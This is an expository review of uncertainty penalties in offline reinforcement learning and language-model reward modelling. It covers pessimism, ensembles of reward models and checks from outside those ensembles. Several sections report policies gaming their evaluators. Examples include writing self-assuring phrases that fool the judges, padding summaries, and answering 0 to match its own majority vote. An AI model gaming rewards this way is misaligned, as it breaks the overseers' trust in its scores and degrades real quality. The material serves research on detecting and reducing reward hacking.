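Suppose one action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, another always pays 3, and the data contains 100 examples of each. The first action is better because it pays 5 on average. But its outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, so an agent that subtracts half of that standard deviation values the action at 2.5 and picks the second one. After 100 examples, the uncertainty about the first action's average is only about 0.5. An agent that subtracts half of that uncertainty instead values the action at 4.75 and picks it.

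MOPO's penalty can make an agent too cautious because it uses predicted noise levels. Lu and colleagues label it "max aleatoric". The problem doesn't show up on the benchmark robots because they are deterministic, but it would matter more for a system that controls traffic or treats patients.

A developer can test for the mistake by training the ensemble on half of the data and then on all of it. Uncertainty from lack of data should fall by roughly 30% when the amount of data doubles, while the noise level should stay about the same. If $u$ hardly changes where data is plentiful, it mostly measures noise. The developer can fix this by penalising the disagreement between the models' average predictions instead of the spread that each one predicts. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four kinds of model, including ensembles and dropout,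 that estimate the two uncertainties separately. It tests whether the models detect unfamiliar environments and how well the agents cope with altered ones.

Sampling noise can also inflate a penalty meant to measure disagreement between models. MOBILE estimates the models' disagreement about value by sampling next states from each of them. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and proposes a calculation that doesn't rely on sampling. Suppose every model correctly predicts an even chance of reaching a state worth 10 or one worth 0. With 10 samples per model, the models' averages will still differ with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the agent would be penalised for disagreement that doesn't exist.

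Avoiding randomness is sometimes a legitimate aim. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that a pessimistic agent may avoid noisy regions to make its returns less variable. A patient might prefer a treatment with a modest, dependable benefit to one with a larger average benefit that often fails. But this preference about risk should have its own coefficient because, unlike model uncertainty, it doesn't go away as data accumulates.

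### Falling back on typical behaviour

Penalising a reward model's uncertainty encourages a language model to stay among responses that the reward model already scores reliably, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents this as the purpose of its penalty. These are mostly ordinary responses. An unusually good answer is, almost by definition, unlike most of the training data, so it tends to get a large penalty.

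The same thing happens when a prompt is ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for a birthday poem without saying whether it should be funny or serious, and an ensemble might reflect both possibilities.

| Poem | Half of the models | Other half | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Serious | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bland | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Any λ above 0.2 selects the bland poem, which is nobody's favourite. Removing the penalty may not be enough to prevent this. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary policy-gradient training on a distribution of reward functions often collapses to average, unspecialised behaviour. The paper treats variety as the rational response to uncertainty about the reward and proposes objectives called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions to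 control that variety. In the poem example, offering one funny poem and one serious poem would satisfy every user.

A developer can detect this cause by drawing many responses to the same prompt at several values of λ. If the responses become more alike as λ rises, and people or a gold model score the best of them lower, the penalty is probably removing good unusual answers along with bad ones. Labelling some of the unusual answers would reduce the penalty on those that turn out to be good, without reducing it on everything else.

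### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues turned the idea behind their bandit into a full algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"). It trains a policy to maximise average return over the plausible environments, with no penalty or bonus for uncertainty, whereas pessimistic methods typically train a policy to do well in the worst environment consistent with the data.

1. Train an ensemble of 100 dynamics models on the dataset.
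2. Pick a recorded state, together with the history that led to it, and pick one of the 100 models.
3. Let the policy act inside that model until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of imagined and recorded steps, and return to stage 2.

Unlike MOPO, NEUBAY keeps the same model for the whole trajectory, so each trajectory takes place in a single world. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past events from step to step. The policy can therefore learn to identify which kind of world it is in and adapt its behaviour, including in the true environment after training.

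Removing the penalty also removes a defence against critics that overestimate returns. NEUBAY relies on long trajectories instead. The critic's target after $H$ imagined steps is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H Q$$

where $Q$ is the critic's own estimate of everything that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, $Q$ has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long trajectory therefore replaces most of the doubtful estimate with predicted rewards, which tend to be more accurate.

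Long trajectories are useful only if the model's predictions stay sensible. The threshold on disagreement and layer normalisation both help with this. Layer normalisation rescales the dynamics network's internal features, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps without layer normalisation. With both safeguards, in nearly all of the tasks that last 1,000 steps, a quarter of trajectories ran for at least 64 to 512 steps.

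Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It set the best average score to date on 7 of them, with a statistically significant lead on 3, but its overall averages were below those of the best pessimistic methods. On the D4RL robots it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for VIPO. On tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best rival that uses a dynamics model. Its results depended heavily on the kind of data.

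| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimistic methods differ from NEUBAY in many ways besides the penalty, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY itself. On their normalised scale, λ = 1 subtracts 1 from the reward when its uncertainty is average. The table gives average scores, and its last two rows leave out the tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

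| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL robots, a small penalty makes no difference and a large one is clearly harmful. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty ruins performance. One possible reason is that the robot's reward is sparse, while the penalty applies at every step and adds up. At average uncertainty with λ = 0.04, the penalties total 12 over 300 steps.

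The penalty produced some large gains that the averages don't show. With the best λ for each dataset, it raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, on Hopper's random data from 24.5 to 48.2, and on one of the robot-hand datasets from 20.8 to 35.9. The best λ was different for each of the three. Heavy penalties significantly lowered the score on six of eight low-quality datasets and made little difference on the medium-expert ones, which already contain good behaviour.

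It is less clear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting as it observes. A version without memory, which sees only the current state, scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots and slightly outscored the full version on the NeoRL robots (66.8 against 64.7). Memory was essential only in the mazes, where the score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it. On the robots, trajectory length mattered far more than memory. When Ni and colleagues ended trajectories once uncertainty passed the 90% quantile of the dataset's uncertainties, instead of the maximum, the D4RL average dropped to 22.5 and the critics' estimates rose far above the actual returns.

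NEUBAY also needs tuning. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as most rival methods do. They recommend NEUBAY for data of low quality or moderate coverage when the agent can adapt after training, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### Caution before further training

Too much caution in offline training can also hinder later learning. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, later training will rarely sample it, so the policy may never learn that the action is good. The paper calls for offline training to produce policies that can remember, explore and correct themselves, and proposes judging a policy by its total return over several episodes in the same environment.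 The usual benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience, so keeping more actions available for later learning usually doesn't improve a policy's score. The paper accepts that moderate caution may still be necessary.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training of a language model led to more reward hacking later, with damage scores of 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. They tried only three settings of DPO's β, which works like a KL coefficient rather than a penalty on uncertain rewards. They argue that caution narrows the range of responses and pushes them away from the reward model's training data, but the measured range was almost the same at all three settings and the responses moved closer to that data.

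### The case for caution

A pessimistic agent gives up some return on average for a guarantee about the worst case. If the true environment is among those the agent considers plausible, its true return can't be lower than the worst return it planned for. The drawback, as Steier notes, is that the policy avoids regions where the data is uninformative, even if their true value is high.

The value of the guarantee depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the bandit, pulling a bad arm ten times loses the agent 4 points. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of health care, where an optimistic policy might recommend treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe. A patient who receives such a treatment doesn't benefit when the agent later improves.

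An agent that maximises its average return would also turn down a treatment with a small chance of killing the patient, provided it had a realistic estimate of that chance. But doctors avoid dangerous treatments, so their records contain few disasters. An ensemble trained on such records may predict a range of moderate outcomes and give almost no weight to a fatal one. Averaging over plausible environments can mislead the agent when the dangerous ones are missing, and a penalty offers some protection against this.

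The bound of $2u(a^*)$ also implies that caution sacrifices little reward when the data contains many examples of near-optimal behaviour. Unfamiliar actions could then increase reward only slightly but could reduce it a lot.

Even very strong pessimism can be harmless if it lowers values evenly. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that has to reach the centre of a circle from a shoulder mounted anywhere on the circle. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with it in other positions. They prove that if the pessimistic values are the same in all four training positions, and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, the agent will with high probability act optimally in the test, no matter how far the values are below the true ones. They also construct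 cases in which mildly pessimistic values that differ between positions lead to worse behaviour than extremely pessimistic values that are the same in every position.

The theorem concerns very wide networks that learn to copy given values, but Weltevrede and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary networks on the simulated arm. Test performance stayed close to optimal with symmetric values, even when the pessimism was ten times the highest possible return, but fell as pessimism grew when the values were asymmetric.

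An uncertainty penalty rarely has this symmetry, because it depends on which states the data cover. If the recordings show the arm mostly in one position, the other three get larger penalties for reasons unrelated to the task. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the policy to act the same way in rotated versions of the same state. In their experiments, this worked better than adding rotated copies to the dataset, but it requires knowing the symmetry in advance.

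### Where pessimism cannot choose

The extreme form of pessimism gives each response the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that this rule can fail on a problem that another method solves. In their setting, each response is good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). A language model supplies several candidates for a prompt, at least one of them good, and the learner has to pick a good one. A reward function is plausible if it agrees with all the training labels and gives at least one candidate a reward of 1.

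Pessimism works in one of their examples, where the possible responses are numbered and, for each prompt, every response up to some unknown cut-off is good. The lowest-numbered candidate must be good wherever the cut-off is, so its lowest plausible reward is 1. Any other candidate might be above the cut-off, so its lowest plausible reward is 0. Pessimism therefore picks a good response without knowing the cut-off.

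In the example where the rule fails, there are infinitely many prompts and only two responses, A and B. On all prompts but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be good or bad. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B on a new prompt, and the training data hasn't revealed which prompt is exceptional. Either response may be bad, since the new prompt could be ordinary or the exception. The lowest plausible reward is therefore 0 for both, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. Yet always choosing A would be wrong on at most one prompt.

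Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem by learning to compare responses instead of scoring them. The learner trains on pairs of one good and one bad response. For a new prompt, it compares every candidate with every other and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose that 3 of 10 candidates are good and the learner correctly judges every comparison between a good and a bad one. Each good candidate then beats all 7 bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat at most the 6 other bad ones, so the winner must be good.

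The failure depends on taking the minimum, which gives an unlikely possibility as much influence as a likely one. Suppose the learner assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to the new prompt being the exception, and equal chances to good and bad wherever a response "may be good or bad". Then A has a mean reward of 0.9995 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, while B's mean and standard deviation are both about 0.5. Subtracting any positive multiple of the standard deviation from the mean leaves A ahead. The construction is therefore a good argument against extreme pessimism, but not against a moderate penalty.

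### Caution that varies by state

The ordinary penalty charges more in uncertain states, but the same λ applies everywhere. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, also lets the degree of caution itself vary from state to state. The method builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates the value of a state from recorded actions only. IQL uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors in one direction. At a setting of τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean of the recorded actions' values, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses one τ for all states, while UNIQ uses

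$$\tau(s) = \tau_{\min} + \frac{\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min}}{1 + e^{\,b\,(u(s) - 1)}}$$

where $u(s)$ is the disagreement among several value estimates and $b$ controls how sharply τ responds to it. UNIQ first divides the disagreement by the size that most of the estimates' one-step errors on held-out data stay below. A $u$ of 1 therefore means that the estimates disagree by about as much as a large ordinary error. Suppose that τ can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and $b$ is 5. Then τ is 0.87 at $u = 0.5$, 0.7 at $u = 1$ and 0.53 at $u = 1.5$. The agent aims for the best recorded action where the data is good and settles for the average one where it is poor.

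On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. Upadhyay estimates that EDAC needs ten times as much memory. UNIQ beat IQL on every dataset. The gains were small on HalfCheetah and larger on Hopper and Walker2d, and Upadhyay attributes the larger gains to more uneven coverage.

UNIQ still needs a penalty strength to be set. Besides adjusting τ, it subtracts κ times the disagreement from its value targets, and Upadhyay chooses κ separately for each task. Upadhyay says that no single κ suits every task, but the scores discussed in the paper are weak support for this. Lowering κ from 1 to 0, which removes this penalty, raised the score from 77.4 to 82.5 on Walker2d's medium data and from 13.7 to 58.1 on Hopper's mixed data. Across the four datasets compared, the average score was 59.4 with κ chosen for each task and 57.7 with κ = 0 throughout, and each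 score came from a single run.

The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. The full method scored 59.3 on Hopper's mixed data in the single run but averaged 101.6 in the main results, over three runs, one of which used the same random seed as the single run. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, more than any method in the paper scored on any dataset.

### Asking for labels or help

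If an agent can ask about rewards it is uncertain of, it doesn't have to choose between exploiting a doubtful estimate and avoiding it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. A fast reward model compares most pairs of responses, and the pairs it is uncertain about go to a stronger language model that reasons before judging. Using the stronger model on every pair would take too much computation. On reward-model benchmarks, choosing pairs by uncertainty did significantly better than choosing the same number at random, and the method also improved policies trained with it. With this method, a good but unusual response can receive a high reward, whereas an uncertainty penalty would have lowered it.

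Asking for help is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. Even an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the goal is an agent that eventually avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

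In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its ordinary algorithm when its current state is close to one it has already asked a relevant question about. Otherwise, it asks a mentor for help. A strong penalty would make the agent avoid the unfamiliar state permanently, whereas one answer from the mentor makes that state and its neighbours familiar.

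If $u$ mostly measures random outcomes, though, the answers won't bring it down, and the agent will keep asking about the same states.

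## Errors that the penalty does not catch

The penalty can be too small when the reward models agree on a wrong score. This error is harder to notice than too large a penalty, which makes the agent overcautious and loses it reward. Suppose that three reward models give a response scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, but people would give it 1. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so even at λ = 5 the penalised reward is 2.5.

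### Twenty-five reward models per task

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles did poorly because every member came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons.

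When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 on its own scores, by 1.96 on the scores of models that shared its pretraining, and by 1.68 on the scores of models that didn't. The measured overestimate was therefore 0.25 using models with the same pretraining, less than half the 0.53 measured using the others. The real overestimate may be larger than both, since all 25 models learned from the same comparisons.

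Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward models | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
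| One | 85.3% | | | |

Varying the pretraining of the reward models more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, but penalising their disagreement brought no overall improvement over their plain mean. With the smallest reward models, the penalty raised the result slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%, but with the largest ones on the assistant task, it lowered the result from 81.6% to 79.7%.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. On the Reddit task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's average score.

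| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | KL coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Mean, different pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| Mean − standard deviation, different pretraining seeds | −0.33 | −0.96 |

This result is more negative than that of Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold model with random mistakes added. Human annotators have consistent habits, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn those same habits.

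The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM-2, a language model that was not. PaLM-2 also rated the ensembles above single reward models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore miss some of their errors.

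### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how training had changed the policies, using reward models with 770 million parameters. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries learned to write short ones with few numbers, because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

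Policies trained against individual ensemble members developed the same habits, so the paper concludes that an ensemble can't prevent them. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because only three of the five members produced a policy whose outputs were about 50% lists, and the ensemble's reward in these tests was the plain mean. A penalty on disagreement might have reduced the lists somewhat.

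The penalty would probably do little to stop a policy from writing ever longer summaries. Suppose that five reward models all learn that longer summaries are better and extend this rule to lengths far outside the data. For every 100 extra characters, the mean of their rewards rises by 1 and the standard deviation by 0.1. The disagreement grows with distance from the data, as it should, but the reward grows ten times as fast. If the penalty is λ times the standard deviation, the penalised reward rises by $1 - 0.1\lambda$ per 100 characters, so the policy gains by writing more as long as λ is below 10.

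Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad but underestimate it far from the training data. Ensembles of critics can make the same error when their dataset is narrow. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that critics trained on Hopper's expert and medium-expert data became overconfident, and that their disagreement was a poor measure of uncertainty outside that data.

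### Judges from different model families

Models from different developers should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tests an ensemble of this kind. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solves GSM8K maths problems. A language model reads each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, although it was given no correct answers during training. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

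Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy had learned to produce kinds of wrong solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

This experiment had no explicit uncertainty penalty, but averaging logarithms already penalises disagreement between evaluators. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average logarithm is the same as if all four had given it 31%, below the ordinary average of 75%. Even so, the policy found responses that avoided this penalty.

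### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of these failures. A judge here is any model that scores responses. Put all the judges on a common scale and write the score that judge $j$ gives to a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is a constant for the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. The constant can't affect which response to a prompt wins, so it can be left out. Now split the error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $d_j$ that belongs to judge $j$ alone:

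$$e_j = c + d_j$$

The error of the mean score is $c + \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average of the individual parts. With many judges, $\bar d$ shrinks towards zero, but $c$ stays. Disagreement depends on how far each judge is from the mean, which is

$$r_j - \bar r = (c + d_j) - (c + \bar d) = d_j - \bar d$$

The shared error cancels, so disagreement contains no information about its size.

Suppose that five judges each have an error variance of 1, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6. The shared part then has a variance of 0.6 and each individual part a variance of 0.4. Averaging five judges divides only the individual variance by five:

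$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = 0.6 + \frac{0.4}{5} = 0.68$$

The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the judges' mean, is

$$\frac{4}{5} \times 0.4 = 0.32$$

Five independent judges would have reduced the error variance to 0.2. To get 0.68 from independent judges, one would need 1/0.68, or about 1.5 of them. For $J$ judges with correlation $\rho$, this effective number of judges is

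$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

It can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand judges are worth no more than 1.67 independent ones.

The table repeats the calculation for five judges at other correlations.

| Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
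| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The second and third columns always add up to 1, the error variance of a single judge. As the judges become more alike, the mean becomes less reliable and the disagreement falls. If a developer compared two ensembles with equally accurate members and trusted the one with less disagreement, they would pick the one with the less reliable mean.

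A penalty can still be useful within a single ensemble, because it will rank responses correctly if the shared error tends to be large wherever the individual errors are large. This condition plausibly holds for gibberish or text in an unfamiliar language. It fails for a long summary or a neat list, where the judges have all learned the same wrong rule.

Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models from several families as judges and estimated that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. No rule was distinguishable from the mean, but only 44 of the problems had any correct answer among the 32, so the test could have missed a moderate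 difference.

Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't correct a bias in its average reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the ensemble's average reward. If that average is biased, the policy approaches the best one for the biased reward.

More searching makes the damage worse, though slowly. If $v$ is the error variance of the mean and the errors are roughly normal, Afrin and Shihab show that picking the best of $K$ responses overstates its quality by at most

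$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average. With $v = 0.68$ and 32 responses, the bound is 2.17. An unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 2.04, while five independent judges would lower it to 1.18. The bound also applies when a search adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors remain as well behaved as before. Reinforcement learning may break that condition, because it moves the policy towards responses with unusually large errors.

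### Why internal scores cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope to detect the shared error by a cleverer analysis of the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside evidence or further assumptions. Take any function $h$ of the response that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j$$

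Every score is unchanged, so anything computed from the scores is unchanged too, although the true quality and the shared error are different.

For example, let $h$ be positive for long answers and negative for short ones. It may be that people prefer long answers and the judges are right, or that people don't care about length and every judge overrates long answers. The scores, the disagreement and the penalty are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking people or using some other source outside the ensemble.

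### The uncertainty estimate becomes a target

So far the problem has been errors in the reward that $u$ misses, but $u$ also has errors of its own. Suppose that the estimated reward is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the estimated uncertainty is too high by $\delta$. The penalised reward then contains an error of

$$\varepsilon - \lambda\delta$$

Maximising the penalised reward favours responses whose reward is greatly overestimated (large positive $\varepsilon$) and whose uncertainty is greatly underestimated (large negative $\delta$). A larger λ gives more weight to errors in the uncertainty estimate $u$.

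The penalty can miss a large overestimate even when the reward models have no shared error. If five models score 100 equally good responses with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, and λ = 1, the response with the highest penalised reward has, on average, a mean score roughly 0.9 too high and an estimated uncertainty of roughly 0.5. This estimate is about half the true value because the five models happen to have overrated the response by similar amounts.

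Statisticians know this problem from confidence bounds. A lower bound that holds for each candidate 95% of the time can fail much more often for the candidate with the highest bound, as *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) notes. The usual correction lowers the bounds enough that they hold together for every candidate that could be selected. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026) applies this correction to choosing among model settings. With normal errors and a known standard deviation, 95% confidence requires λ = 1.64 for a single candidate and λ = 3.9 for a thousand. A language model can produce far more than a thousand responses, and for $10^{100}$ candidates λ would have to be about 21. The correction also assumes that $u$ is right for every candidate, which may not be true.

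The closest thing to direct evidence comes from drug design. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, trained a model that writes molecules as strings of text. They based the reward on a network that predicts how strongly a molecule acts on EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. This predictor was trained on only 800 molecules, and they used a second one, trained on about 36,000, as a proxy for true potency. Without any correction, the model found molecules whose potency the first predictor overestimated by about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, and the gap grew during training.

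They compared two remedies. The first added low uncertainty to the score as another component, which is similar to subtracting a penalty. The second kept the score unchanged and gave uncertain molecules less weight when updating the policy. Both lowered the estimated uncertainty and narrowed the gap between the two predictors. But when uncertainty was part of the score, the policy produced about as many false hits (molecules that looked active but weren't) as it did with no correction. Weighting the updates raised the share of hits that were real from about half to three quarters and nearly doubled the number of real hits.

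In a separate test, Medina and Janet created the prediction errors artificially, so that the uncertainty estimate $u$ was exact. Including $u$ in the score nearly halved the number of false hits in this test, but did little when $u$ was itself a prediction, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting errors in $u$. However, the two tests also differed in other ways, and the real predictor's $u$ mostly measured noise in the data. Medina and Janet offer a different explanation, that mixing confidence into the score distorts the policy's objective.

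A policy can exploit agreement much more blatantly when it produces the votes itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a language model that was rewarded when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own answers to that question. It learned to answer 0 to different problems, so its answers always agreed and it earned the full reward. In one case the correct answer, 68.4 grams, appeared in its working just before the final 0. A policy can't change the votes of a frozen ensemble in this way, but it can search for responses on which the ensemble agrees.

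The penalty also misses large errors in some learned dynamics models. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trained a policy from camera images with a penalty on ensemble disagreement. The policy still failed often and entered situations where the model was badly wrong, although without the penalty it learned nothing useful. The penalty may have been too weak, or $u$ may have been too low where the model was wrong.

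A second ensemble that is not used in training could distinguish between these explanations. If $u$ falls on the training ensemble while the members of the second ensemble disagree as much as before, the policy is exploiting the uncertainty estimate. If disagreement falls in both ensembles and the true reward is still poor, the more likely cause is an error that they share.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

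The most reliable remedy is an exact check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a test that a program must pass. For a small share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy no longer collapsed when they did this for 10% of problems, and it declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

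The use of logarithms may explain why so few checks were enough. Suppose a trick makes an answer wrong but raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%. On an unchecked problem, the policy gains about 0.1. On a checked problem, where the probability might drop to 0.1%, it loses 6.8. If one problem in ten is checked, the policy clearly loses on average by using the trick. If one in a hundred is checked, the average gain and loss are nearly equal. If the policy had been able to tell which problems were checked, it could have used the trick only on the others.

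Most requests to language models have no exact answer, so people or another model must provide the check, and they make errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the check looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If the check has an independent error with variance 0.3, the ensemble in the example will appear to have an error variance of 0.98 instead of 0.68. The solution is to use two checks with independent errors, measure the ensemble's error against each, multiply the two results for each response, and average the products. The noise from the checks then cancels.

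Finding two such checks is difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that the models tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders, so at least one was a poor measure of quality.

A guarantee about the error also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab estimated the error variance at about 0.017, but guaranteeing an upper limit on it required a safety margin of about 0.61. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

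Detecting a large shared error takes far fewer human labels. A developer can ask people to compare 100 of the trained policy's answers with answers from the original model. If the reward models predict that the new answers will win 90% of the time and people prefer them only 60% of the time, the gap is about six times the sampling error. The developer has to use answers from the current policy and repeat the check as training continues, because labels on answers from earlier versions of the model reveal little about habits that training has since created.

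Labelling only the answers on which reward models disagree would miss the errors the models share. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a second policy to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low, then uses them to improve the reward model. This can repair many errors made by only one model, but the search excludes responses that both models overrate. The labelled set should therefore also include some answers drawn at random, or some with high reward and low disagreement.

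### More varied members

Varying the pretraining helped in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but it requires several pretraining runs. They released their 15 pretrained models for others to build on. Combining existing models from different developers takes much less compute. However, in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, four evaluators chosen this way still accepted the same wrong solutions.

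A developer can also give each member different data. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks items for users, trains each reward model on a different part of the data stream and subtracts 0.01 standard deviations from the mean. According to the paper, any bias shared by all the members remains. For example, if the recorded data consistently favours certain items, every part of the stream will contain that bias.

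Forcing the members to disagree is less promising. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded a copy of a language model for making predictions that differed from the original's. At one setting, the spread between the two models grew to 2.74 times its normal size, but the ensemble's predictions of new text became slightly worse because the members' average accuracy fell by more than the ensemble gained from the extra variety. In the earlier equations, forced disagreement can increase the individual errors $d_j$ without changing the shared error $c$, which makes the penalty larger but no more informative.

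### Distance from the training data

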